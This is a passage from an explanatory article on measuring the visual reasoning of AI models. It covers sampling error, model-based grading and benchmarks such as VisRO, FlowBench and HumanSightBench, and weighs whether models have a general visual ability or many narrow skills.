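More attempts reduce only the second term, which comes from random variation between attempts. The first term comes from some items being harder than others, and only more items reduce it.

This matters when the number of attempts is limited. Suppose an evaluator can make 600 attempts, and the model's chance of success is spread evenly across sheets from 0 to 100%. Trying 600 sheets once each gives a margin of error of about ±4.0 points, while trying 100 sheets six times each gives about ±6.5. A generator can produce new sheets with little effort, so one attempt at each is the better way to measure accuracy. Repeats are useful when the evaluator wants to know how consistent the model is, or cares only about those 100 sheets.

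Variants cause a similar problem because four versions of one puddle sheet are not independent. Miller describes clustered standard errors, which account for this by grouping related questions. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Kelly's team similarly resampled whole families, which gave margins on family pass^4 ranging from ±4.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to ±8.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 1.1-point gap between GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon is therefore no evidence that one is better.

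Comparing two models on the same items narrows the margin of error, as VPBench's paired resampling did for markers. Detecting small differences still takes many questions. In an example by Miller, detecting a three-point difference four times out of five takes about 970 questions, assuming each is repeated enough to average out chance variation between attempts. With one attempt per question, the same formula gives about 3,900.

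Some evaluators remove run-to-run variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model that way. A model that would have solved a sheet 60% of the time may then solve it every time, and one that would have solved it 40% of the time may never solve it. The scores look stable, but the evaluator has changed the model's behaviour and can no longer see which sheets it would have solved only some of the time.

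### When a model grades the answers

Unlike the letter on the puddle sheet, open answers need a judge, and most evaluators now use a language model. For Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the question, the reference answer and the response without its reasoning, and replied yes or no. It was told to treat "ten" and 10 as a match, for example, and likewise 180 minutes and 3 hours.

A grader can wrongly reject right answers or wrongly accept wrong ones. If it rejects a share $r$ of the right answers and accepts a share $w$ of the wrong ones, a model with true accuracy $a$ appears to score

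$$a(1-r) + (1-a)w.$$

With $r$ at 2% and $w$ at 10%, a model with 60% accuracy scores 62.8%, and one with 95% accuracy scores 93.6%. The grader's errors shrink the gap between the two models from 35 points to 31.

All-correct measures are especially sensitive to correct answers being marked wrong. If a grader rejected 0.3% of correct answers at random, a perfect model's family pass^4 would drop to about 95%. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged 3% of them, or about 0.3% of all answers, as possibly correct. These cases are probably concentrated in a few ambiguous questions, so they would lower the score less than random errors would. The review didn't cover answers marked correct, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers Gemini accepted.

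A sound check therefore has people mark a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers without seeing the grader's verdict. A few other checks are cheap:

- **Planted answers.** The evaluator feeds the grader reworded correct answers, near misses and empty replies, and counts its mistakes.
- **A judge from another company.** Gemini graded its own relatives in Humanity's First Exam, and the lead of OpenAI's models doesn't exclude a small bias.
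- **Repeated grading.** *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents on industrial maintenance, ran its grader five times per answer and averaged the results. This reduces random errors, but a grader that misreads a rule will misread it five times.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to score unclear replies and refusals. In Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. If "B, or possibly C" counts as correct, Claude's score rises more than the others'. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a user who needs an answer, but a refusal doesn't show that the model misjudged the picture. An evaluator testing visual judgment should therefore report refusals separately.

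## Judging whether the ability extends beyond training

Outsiders can't see all the training data of the leading models, so they can't prove that a test item lies beyond it, even if a program has just drawn the item. A wrong answer doesn't prove that an item was unfamiliar either, since models miscounted ordinary circles in BlindTest.

Evaluators can still make useful comparisons. They can pair familiar items with unfamiliar ones that are otherwise alike, or start from a known set of items and apply a distribution shift, such as harder items or a new drawing style. They can also train a small model themselves, so that they know which items were in its training data, and compare the leading models with it.

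### Familiar and unfamiliar shapes

Models matched nameable silhouettes better than the nameless shapes of LAS&T, and Qwen3-VL-8B matched ordinary shapes better than squiggles. This may be because these models compare names and have no general way to compare outlines. Shahgir and colleagues support this explanation by comparing the model's internal vectors at the reference shape with those at the four options. They counted an item as solved if the right option was the most similar. On squiggles, this method was right 86.1% of the time, 29 points higher than the model's own best answers. On ordinary shapes, the difference was only 0.1 points. They conclude that the model has enough visual information about the squiggles but doesn't compare them properly without names.

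Zhang disputes this. The readout is given the locations of the shapes, which the model has to find for itself, and it can easily match exact copies. Zhang's own probe, which read only the answer position, beat the model by 21 points on random curves and by 19 points on nameable shapes, although both were more accurate on the nameable shapes. Unfamiliar shapes were harder for this model, but it also failed to use much of what the probe could read about familiar ones. A lower score on unfamiliar items is therefore weak evidence that a model handles them differently.

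### Changes of angle and appearance

Changing only how a task is presented can reveal that a model depends on a familiar format. In *Decoupling the Components of Geometric Understanding in Vision Language Models*, Kosoy, Dahmani and colleagues (2025) used a test that cognitive scientists had devised for the Munduruku, an Amazonian people. Each item asks for the odd one out among six figures. The main model tested was Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, so the result describes an older model.

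Kosoy and colleagues also made versions of four sets of figures in which all six figures have the same orientation. Gemini did almost as well as 15 American adults when that orientation was 90 degrees, but worse at other angles. It did worst when the figures had different random angles. The angle made little difference to how well the adults did. The researchers note that teaching materials tend to show figures in standard positions, whereas people also handle real objects. That would explain the pattern, but the adults also practised first on two items with feedback, one of them about orientation, while the model had only a short written instruction.

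A test that alters an object's appearance also needs a rule for how much change is too much. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gives made-up names to 90 things, from familiar objects to new ones, and alters their pictures in up to 20 steps. Models kept using a newly learned name for more of the altered pictures than people did, and both models and people accepted changes of texture more readily than changes of shape. A test that counted only how many altered pictures were still recognised would have scored the models above people, even though the models may have applied the name too broadly.

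### VisRO's two test splits

*AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced VisRO, a collection of 24 computer-generated tasks that resemble children's puzzles and cognitive tests. They include counting overlapping objects, following a path through a maze, fitting jigsaw pieces, folding paper and working out which cube a flat pattern makes. A program builds and draws each scene and computes the answer from it, so scoring needs no human or model judge.

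The training data covers four levels of difficulty, and the standard test split contains new items from the same levels. The shifted split, which Han and colleagues call out-of-distribution, contains items that are harder than any in training or that the program builds or draws differently. Each split has 600 items per task, of which the leading models answered only 60. They worked zero-shot and without tools, at their highest reasoning effort.

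The next table shows accuracy in percent, first on the standard split and then on the shifted one. For the last four tasks, it compares the shifted items with the hardest level in training.

| Task | Main change in the shifted split | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Free (coloured pipes on a grid) | Another way of building the paths, new rendering | 95.0 → 100.0 | 95.0 → 90.0 | 55.0 → 36.7 |
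| Metro map | Four new drawing styles | 91.7 → 76.7 | 95.0 → 93.3 | 83.3 → 63.3 |
| Find the same icons | 25 icons instead of 20, more matching pairs | 88.3 → 78.3 | 96.7 → 86.7 | 80.0 → 53.3 |
| Count the blocks | At least 45 blocks instead of 30 | 93.3 → 88.3 | 65.0 → 8.3 | 25.0 → 6.7 |
| Added or removed blocks | 12 to 16 changes instead of 8 to 10 | 91.7 → 96.7 | 90.0 → 38.3 | 41.7 → 0.0 |
| Unfold a cube | 12 views instead of 10, symbols that differ in direction | 98.3 → 81.7 | 81.7 → 41.7 | 65.0 → 5.0 |
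| All 24 tasks | | 92.6 → 80.6 | 87.6 → 73.0 | 71.3 → 48.7 |

Here, "out-of-distribution" means different from VisRO's own training set, which these companies had no part in making. GPT-6 Astra came out before VisRO, so it can't have trained on the released items, but it may have trained on many other mazes, metro maps and cube patterns. For this model, both splits contain new pictures of well-known kinds of puzzle, and either split could be closer to its training data.

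The 12-point drop for GPT-6 Astra is too large to be chance, since the overall scores are uncertain by only one or two points. But it doesn't measure the effect of novelty alone, because many of the shifted items are also harder and the standard score includes the easiest of the four levels. Comparing the shifted items with only the hardest standard ones would be fairer, and a human baseline on both splits would show how much harder the shifted items are for people.

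Results also varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well on the shifted split as on the unshifted one in eight of the 24 tasks. About half of its total drop came from three tasks. By far the largest drop was on logic matrices, from 96.7% to 20.0%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 98.3% on both splits of that task, so the shifted items are solvable. Each split has only 60 items per task, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance, but GPT-6 Astra's drop on logic matrices is too large for that.

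An evaluator who builds a new test can separate difficulty from appearance by varying them independently. Suppose a model gets these scores on puddle sheets:

| Accuracy in % | Clean black outlines | Chalk-like outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Five dents | 90 | 86 |
| Eight dents | 75 | 55 |

The model scores 35 points lower in the last cell of the table than in the first. Extra dents alone lower the score by 15 points, and chalk alone lowers it by 4. The other 16 points are lost only when both change. Comparing only the first and last cells would hide these separate effects and treat the whole drop as a loss on "new" items. Testing people on the same four sets of sheets would show whether chalk makes eight dents hard for everyone to make out.

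### A small model with known training

The term "out-of-distribution" has its proper meaning for a model trained on VisRO. Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from 2025, on 600,000 examples of six VisRO tasks mixed with 100,000 general examples, and kept the vision encoder frozen. The table shows results on those six tasks.

| Accuracy in % | Standard split | Shifted split |
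|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, zero-shot | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on VisRO | 49.9 | 23.9 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B, trained on VisRO | 62.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, zero-shot | 82.2 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, zero-shot | 62.8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, zero-shot | 31.7 | 12.2 |

Training raised the small Qwen model's accuracy by 37.9 points on standard items and 14.8 on shifted ones, so about two fifths of the gain carried over. GPT-6 Astra kept 87% of its standard score on the shifted items, while the trained Qwen model kept 48%. These results are not enough to conclude that the small model learned narrow tricks and that GPT-6 Astra has a general ability.

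The other rows make this less convincing. Qwen3.5-397B, which was not trained on VisRO, kept only 38% of its score on the shifted items. Weak models seem to lose a large share of their score on these items whether or not they trained on VisRO, because the items are harder.

A better comparison is between PaliGemma 2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which have almost the same standard score. PaliGemma 2 lost 31.1 points after VisRO training. Claude lost 22.8 points without that training, nearly three-quarters as much. The extra 8.3 points may reflect dependence on the training items, but the difference is only just larger than sampling error would explain. The models also differ greatly in size, and Claude wrote tens of thousands of tokens per item, while the small models answered directly.

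Training on more tasks did not remove the problem. When the team trained the same small Qwen model on all 24 tasks, it scored 57.6% on the standard split and 17.9% on the shifted one. In a separate experiment on the six tasks, the team let the vision encoder process each picture repeatedly, guided by the question. This raised the scores to 64.6% on the standard split and 32.4% on the shifted one, which is still a drop of about half.

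### FlowBench and distance judgments

Some results suggest that leading models can do more than their failures on simple figures imply. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model a scene, describes a movement that hasn't happened, such as an object sliding 12 centimetres to the left, and asks about the result, such as which of four other objects will be closest. One part of the test uses simulated homes, and the other uses frames from robot videos of real tabletops, where a later frame supplies the answer.

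| Accuracy in % | Real tabletops | Simulated homes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 37.6 | 35.8 |
| People | 77.2 | 64.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 89.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 88.4 | 54.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 85.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on simulated homes | 59.6 | 76.3 |

On real tabletops, the two leading models beat people by the widest margin on questions with a distance limit, such as whether an object will end up within 15 centimetres of another. People got 71.3% right, compared with 85.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 80.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. The human score comes from twelve people, three of whom wrote the study, and two participants said that judging centimetres from a single picture felt unnatural. The prompts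 give the width of a visible object, which a model can use to calculate distances.

People correctly answered 84% of the questions where the movement left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% of those where it changed the answer. They seem to have sometimes judged the scene as it was before the movement. GPT-6 Astra showed a weaker form of this bias. Its accuracy rose from 89.9% to 93.0% when it saw the later frame and no longer had to work out the movement.

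The robot videos are public, so the models may have trained on them, including the later frames. The movements in the simulated homes can't have been in the training data because the team's software generated them. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.8 points lower on the simulated scenes at low effort, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 28.7 points lower. People, who had seen neither set before, scored 13 points lower, and their scores dropped mostly on the same kinds of question. Liu and colleagues therefore think the models scored lower mainly because the simulated scenes are harder. The scenes are larger, the objects are further away, and the prompt doesn't give the size of any object for reference.

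That explains some of the drop, but the models lost more than twice as much as people did. Part of the difference could come from the models' earlier exposure to the videos or their greater need for the size information. The human score for the simulated homes rests on 120 answers, so it could be off by about eight points. To help explain the difference, the team suggests testing the models on new videos recorded after their training ended and adding an object's size to the simulated prompts.

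### Floor plans from photographs

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests whether an AI agent can draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of the interior, a task most people have never tried. The plan has to show the rooms, their sizes and the doors between them. The agent does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes from one to the next.

Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. If the real hall leads to the kitchen, the bathroom and the bedroom, but the drawn plan connects the bedroom to the kitchen instead of the hall, the plans share two of the four distinct connections between them, and this part of the score is 0.5. The rest depends mostly on the numbers of doors and rooms. Rotated and mirrored plans get full credit. Andon Labs then rescales the score so that a random plan gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

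Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497. GPT-5.5, one of the three best models when the test came out in May 2026, scored 0.362, and several older models did no better than random plans. Matching people on this task is impressive because the answer isn't visible in any single photograph.

The tie doesn't show that the models' spatial ability equals people's in general. People did only 12 of the 50 apartments, and the score puts little weight on exact positions. Most homes also follow a few common patterns, such as bathrooms opening off a hall, so a model that knows these patterns can get some connections right without working them out from the photographs. The notes help it collect such patterns, though people know them too. A control run with photographs from a different apartment of similar size would show how much of the score could come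 from knowing typical layouts.

Property listings often show photographs and a floor plan together, so this task may also be close to the training data. The result is better evidence that a model can combine many views of a place than that it can handle tasks unlike those in its training data.

### Uneven scores across 21 abilities

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions that people find easy, divided into 21 groups. A question qualified only if three people independently answered it correctly within 60 seconds. The table shows how the two models with the highest overall scores did on some of the groups.

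| Ability (pass@3 in %) | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising grids | 81 | 92.6 | 63.0 |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 89.9 | 84.2 |
| Mirror images | 64 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Colour | 156 | 65.4 | 69.2 |
| Reading characters | 484 | 53.9 | 66.9 |
| Understanding text content | 137 | 45.3 | 42.3 |
| Counting | 131 | 27.5 | 22.9 |
| All questions | 2,876 | 65.6 | 63.9 |

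GPT-6 Astra's scores range from 27.5% to 92.6%, a wider spread than chance could produce. Some mistakes look like the recalled answers in VLMBias. A speech bubble contained the misspelled word "cirto", and four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout". In another item, GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121 as the number of rings of one colour. The right answer was 106, and three people seem unlikely to have counted them all within a minute.

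The way questions were selected probably lowered the scores. After the human check, the team removed questions that models already answered well, without stating which models it used or the threshold for removal. This may also be why scores for the same ability are so different elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 88.3% of VisRO's standard questions about counting clustered objects. On FlowBench, it scored 82.3% when counting nearby objects on real tabletops but 39.7% in simulated homes. A single counting score would therefore be of little use for predicting how well the model will count objects in a new picture.

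### A general ability or many skills

These results fit two accounts of what the models have learned. In the first, a leading model has a general visual ability with gaps. It can compare, trace and count almost anything, but it fails when detail is lost, objects crowd together or depth is unclear. In the second, it has learned a very large number of separate skills that together cover most of what people ask. It can then judge an unfamiliar picture only if the picture is close enough to those that one of these skills covers.

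With wide enough coverage, the two accounts predict similar scores on ordinary tests. They differ more clearly on four kinds of experiment:

| Experiment | General ability with gaps | Many learned skills |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the appearance of the items | Little loss if the details stay clear | Growing loss as the pictures become less like the training data |
| Compare models from different companies | Similar weak points, because the models have similar designs | Different strengths, because the companies use different data |
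| Train a model on one task | Gains on other tasks that need the same operation | Gains mostly on similar items |
| Combine two steps that a model can do separately | Success about as often as both steps succeed | Extra failures, because the combination is new |

The evidence is mixed on whether the ability extends to images that look different from those in training. New paths and rendering in Flow Free did not lower GPT-6 Astra's score, and new drawing styles for metro maps barely affected Gemini 4 Argon. Both results favour a general ability. But Claude Opus 5.5 lost about 18 points on the changed Flow Free puzzles and about 20 on the restyled metro maps, where GPT-6 Astra also lost 15.

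Comparisons between companies partly support each account. In an earlier round of HumanSightBench, all eight models failed in three attempts on 16% of the questions overall and 62% of the counting questions. These shared failures suggest a common weakness, but they would also occur if questions were faulty or had been selected for difficulty.

In one VisRO task, the model has to find which outline is part of a heap of overlapping ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 48.3%. In another, the model has to read overlapping symbols in a given order of colours. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.0% and Gemini scored 81.7%. If each model had a single ability to separate overlapping shapes, the model that did better on one task should also do better on the other. The tasks differ in other ways, such as the need to track colours, but a reversal this large is easier to explain if the models learned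 partly separate skills.

Training on one task often improves performance on others, which suggests a more general ability. Zhang trained a few attention heads to match parts of objects in photographs, and accuracy also rose on other tests of matching points between pictures. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B only on simulated homes, yet its accuracy on real tabletops rose by 16.9 points. It improved by 17.9 points when it was shown the result of the movement, so the training mainly helped it recognise where things are. However, its score for counting nearby objects in real pictures fell from 38.2% to 29.5%.

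In the clearest test of combining steps, Zhang checked whether a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, could name the marked shape in the first picture and whether it could find the letter of a named shape in the second. If the model had done one step after the other, it would have answered about 82% of the nameable-shape questions correctly, but it got 63%. It had both skills but often failed to use them together, as the second account predicts.

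Small open models are better described as having many partly overlapping skills than as having one general ability. The leading models keep more of their accuracy when test items change, which gives more support to a general ability. But they also fail suddenly on particular tasks, as GPT-6 Astra does on logic matrices, so it is still risky to assume that success on one kind of unfamiliar picture will carry over to another.
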